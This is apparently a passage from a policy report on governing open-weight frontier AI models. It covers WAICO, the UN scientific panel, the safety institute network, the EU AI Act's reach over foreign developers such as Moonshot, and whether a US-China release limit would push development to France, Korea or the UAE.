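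Neither Singapore nor the UAE clearly belongs to one side. Both signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, as did India, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The declaration is a US-led statement on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Washington could use such partnerships, and its control over chips, to press some third countries to follow an agreement. But the ANI report lists neither France nor any other EU country among the ten participants.

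### What the international forums can do

A wider forum could bring these countries into an agreement if it had the right members and enough power. The four most relevant forums differ considerably.

| Forum | Members | Powers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members by November 2026, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Its council can decide by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus | Encourages members to develop an open-source ecosystem together |
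| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Reports on evidence without prescribing policy | Can report on risks and benefits |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU, including the United States, France and Singapore | Shares methods and runs joint tests | Has no common rule on releases |
| Proposed BRICS open-source community | Would draw on the BRICS countries, including China, India and the UAE | None announced | Would promote open models |

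WAICO is the most ambitious of them. Eight more countries soon joined the 29 that signed its founding agreement in July. Its members include Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa but not Singapore or the UAE, according to the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standards project in China. No G7 or EU country signed in July, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out. So many WAICO members use Chinese models, but almost none apart from China could publish a strong one.

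The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China was the first to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and Russia accepted it later in November. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks WAICO could eventually adopt binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. He warns that because so few ratifications are required, a handful of states could take decisions in WAICO's name.

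Even with full membership, fairly few votes could be enough. Two-thirds of the members must attend, which means 26 out of 38, and two-thirds of those voting must agree, which means 18 if everyone present votes. (Magliveras gives 13 as the number for 29 members, but two-thirds of the 20 who would have to attend is 14.)

WAICO's members seem more interested in getting models than in restricting them. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at the organization's first meeting, in Beijing in November, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to AI models and computing for all countries. Testing might be easier to agree on, since testing a model before release would not deprive members of it unless somebody acted on the results. An expert quoted by CEIAS, a Central European research institute, says some leading Chinese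 models fail safety tests more often than comparable Western ones, and that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing.

The UN has the broadest membership but the least power to make rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for the scientific panel and for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments. The panel issued a preliminary report in 2026, and the dialogue first met that July. Neither can set a threshold for releasing weights, and according to Magliveras, the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The United States voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them.

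In practice, a handful of countries could stop nearly all of the strongest models from being published, because few companies can train them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That is a strong argument about fairness, since billions of people would live with an agreement they had no part in.

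The safety institutes have more of the necessary skills. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. China was not invited to join. The institutes can test Chinese models after release, but the network gives them no access before then. It also can't order any developer to delay a release.

Xi made the BRICS proposal at the group's summit in New Delhi, along with a plan for a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). India, the host, prefers flexible rules to strict international ones. A shared platform could give members somewhere to run models that are too large for their own machines, and whoever operated it could block misuse. The proposal, however, is meant to give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems.

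### Trump and Xi on global rules

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that AI is "almost completely good" but has "some bad elements" that need careful management. He also said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" and promised to block anything that would control or stifle the technology, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

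Xi compared the leaders to passengers in the same boat and urged them to keep trade and technology development open (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Trump includes his call for coordination on AI risks but no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

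The two leaders are closer on open weights than these speeches suggest, because neither has asked for a global limit on releases. Xi wants shared rules and technical standards, but in July he urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and warned against "overstretching the national security concept". A rule that kept the best Chinese models private would be hard to reconcile with either statement.

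Trump's position allows an agreement with Xi, since two governments can set their own rules without creating a global regulator. But it would make the agreement harder to extend to other countries, because American diplomats would have to ask France and South Korea to accept the same limit while Trump opposed any international rules on AI.

Some of the countries they would need to persuade may be more willing than Washington. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said in Shenzhen the day before Trump's speech that the lack of global AI governance is an "enormous risk" and that it is "past time" to develop international frameworks.

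### What EU law can reach

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already applies to foreign open-weight models. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering a model for free counts as placing it on the market if it is part of the company's commercial activity, and so does posting the weights for download. Publishing a model's weights, which generally takes the model out of US export controls, can therefore bring it under the AI Act.

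The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the computing threshold in China's draft catalogue. By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, K3 would exceed the Act's threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion fragments of text, about 3% more than it used for Kimi K2. Reinforcement learning and other later training also count toward the total. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, size or number of users.

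Open-weight models with a genuinely free licence are exempt from some paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk. The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and tampering;
- document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data;
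- appoint a representative in the EU if the company is based elsewhere.

Some of these duties don't fit open weights well. A developer can't protect a file from theft after giving it to everyone, and it often won't hear about incidents on other people's machines. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Act's voluntary code of practice therefore encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on explaining risks to users. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code, but no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

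The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the computing threshold. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice could arrive well before the weights are public. But a Chinese company could argue that it owed no notice because it had not decided to offer the model in Europe, and the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release. The United States and China have not yet promised each other similar notice.

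Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million.

#### A developer with no European office

Suppose the Commission opened a case against Moonshot over K3. It could test the model without Moonshot's help, because the weights are public. It could impose a fine, but if Moonshot had no property in Europe and refused to pay, the Commission would need help from Chinese courts to collect it. It would be unlikely to get that help. The Commission would have more influence over Moonshot's European income, such as subscriptions to Moonshot's own service and fees from large hosts.

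A developer could also try to stay out of the EU market. Tencent, another Chinese company, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the duties of the model's provider. The Commission can then act against that company, which is within its reach. The company would find it hard to evaluate somebody else's trillion-parameter model, so it would probably choose a different one.

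None of this affects copies that people have already downloaded. A user in Lyon could keep K3 even if the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw it. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing K3's refusals might take less than a millionth of that computing, and a criminal would be unlikely to register with the Commission even if required to.

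EU law is therefore more useful against Mistral than against Moonshot. Mistral has its headquarters, staff and many of its customers in the EU, so it could not easily ignore an order. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit and the Commission applied a similar one to models with systemic risk, the three would cover most of the companies now able to publish a frontier model. But the Act doesn't let the Commission enforce an agreement between two other governments, so it would need evidence about the model to justify holding back Europe's leading AI company.

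### Would development move elsewhere?

The case for a bilateral agreement is that the United States and China control the next advance in AI capability. American companies have the strongest closed models, and Chinese companies have the strongest open ones. Developers elsewhere learn from the models and technical reports that Chinese companies publish, so some of them would slow down if the strongest Chinese releases stopped.

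The opposing case is that a halt would create a large market for whoever carried on. Governments and businesses that want a model they control would have a reason to pay Mistral or SK Telecom to build one. Chinese engineers might also leave. Manus's move to Singapore showed that a business can relocate, although Beijing later stopped its sale to Meta. American chip controls would not necessarily prevent such a move, because neither France nor South Korea is among the five countries that Commerce has singled out for a high risk of diversion.

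A lead can also disappear quickly. According to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI found in 2024 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and the gap has narrowed since. French or Korean developers might catch up with Chinese ones as fast, particularly if the Chinese companies had stopped publishing open-weight models and their customers had switched to other developers.

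Which case proved right would depend partly on which models the agreement covered. A ban on publishing any model above a certain size would leave many users looking for a new supplier. A limit on models that give serious help with biological weapons would let users keep most of what they use now, so fewer customers and investors would have reason to go elsewhere. With only two members, a narrow agreement would probably last longer than a broad one, but perhaps still for months rather than years.

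UK AISI could settle much of this by removing the refusals from the best French, Korean and Emirati open models and giving them the same cyber and biology tests as K3. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could provide a useful delay if those models were more than a year behind the Chinese ones, but it would achieve little if they were three months behind, unless the French, Korean and Emirati governments joined. Testers should also record which models their developers trained from scratch. The university in Abu Dhabi replaced its Qwen base within months, but that is little evidence of how strong a model it could build without new Chinese releases to learn from.

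China's export catalogue may provide a more direct test. If the final version delays a flagship model for several months, researchers can see how its users respond. They might keep using K3 and wait, which would suggest that a pause can hold for a while. Or downloads and new derivatives might shift to Mistral, which might then get the money for a much larger training run. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, but that doesn't answer the question because the delay has been short and the company gave its users GLM-5.4 instead.
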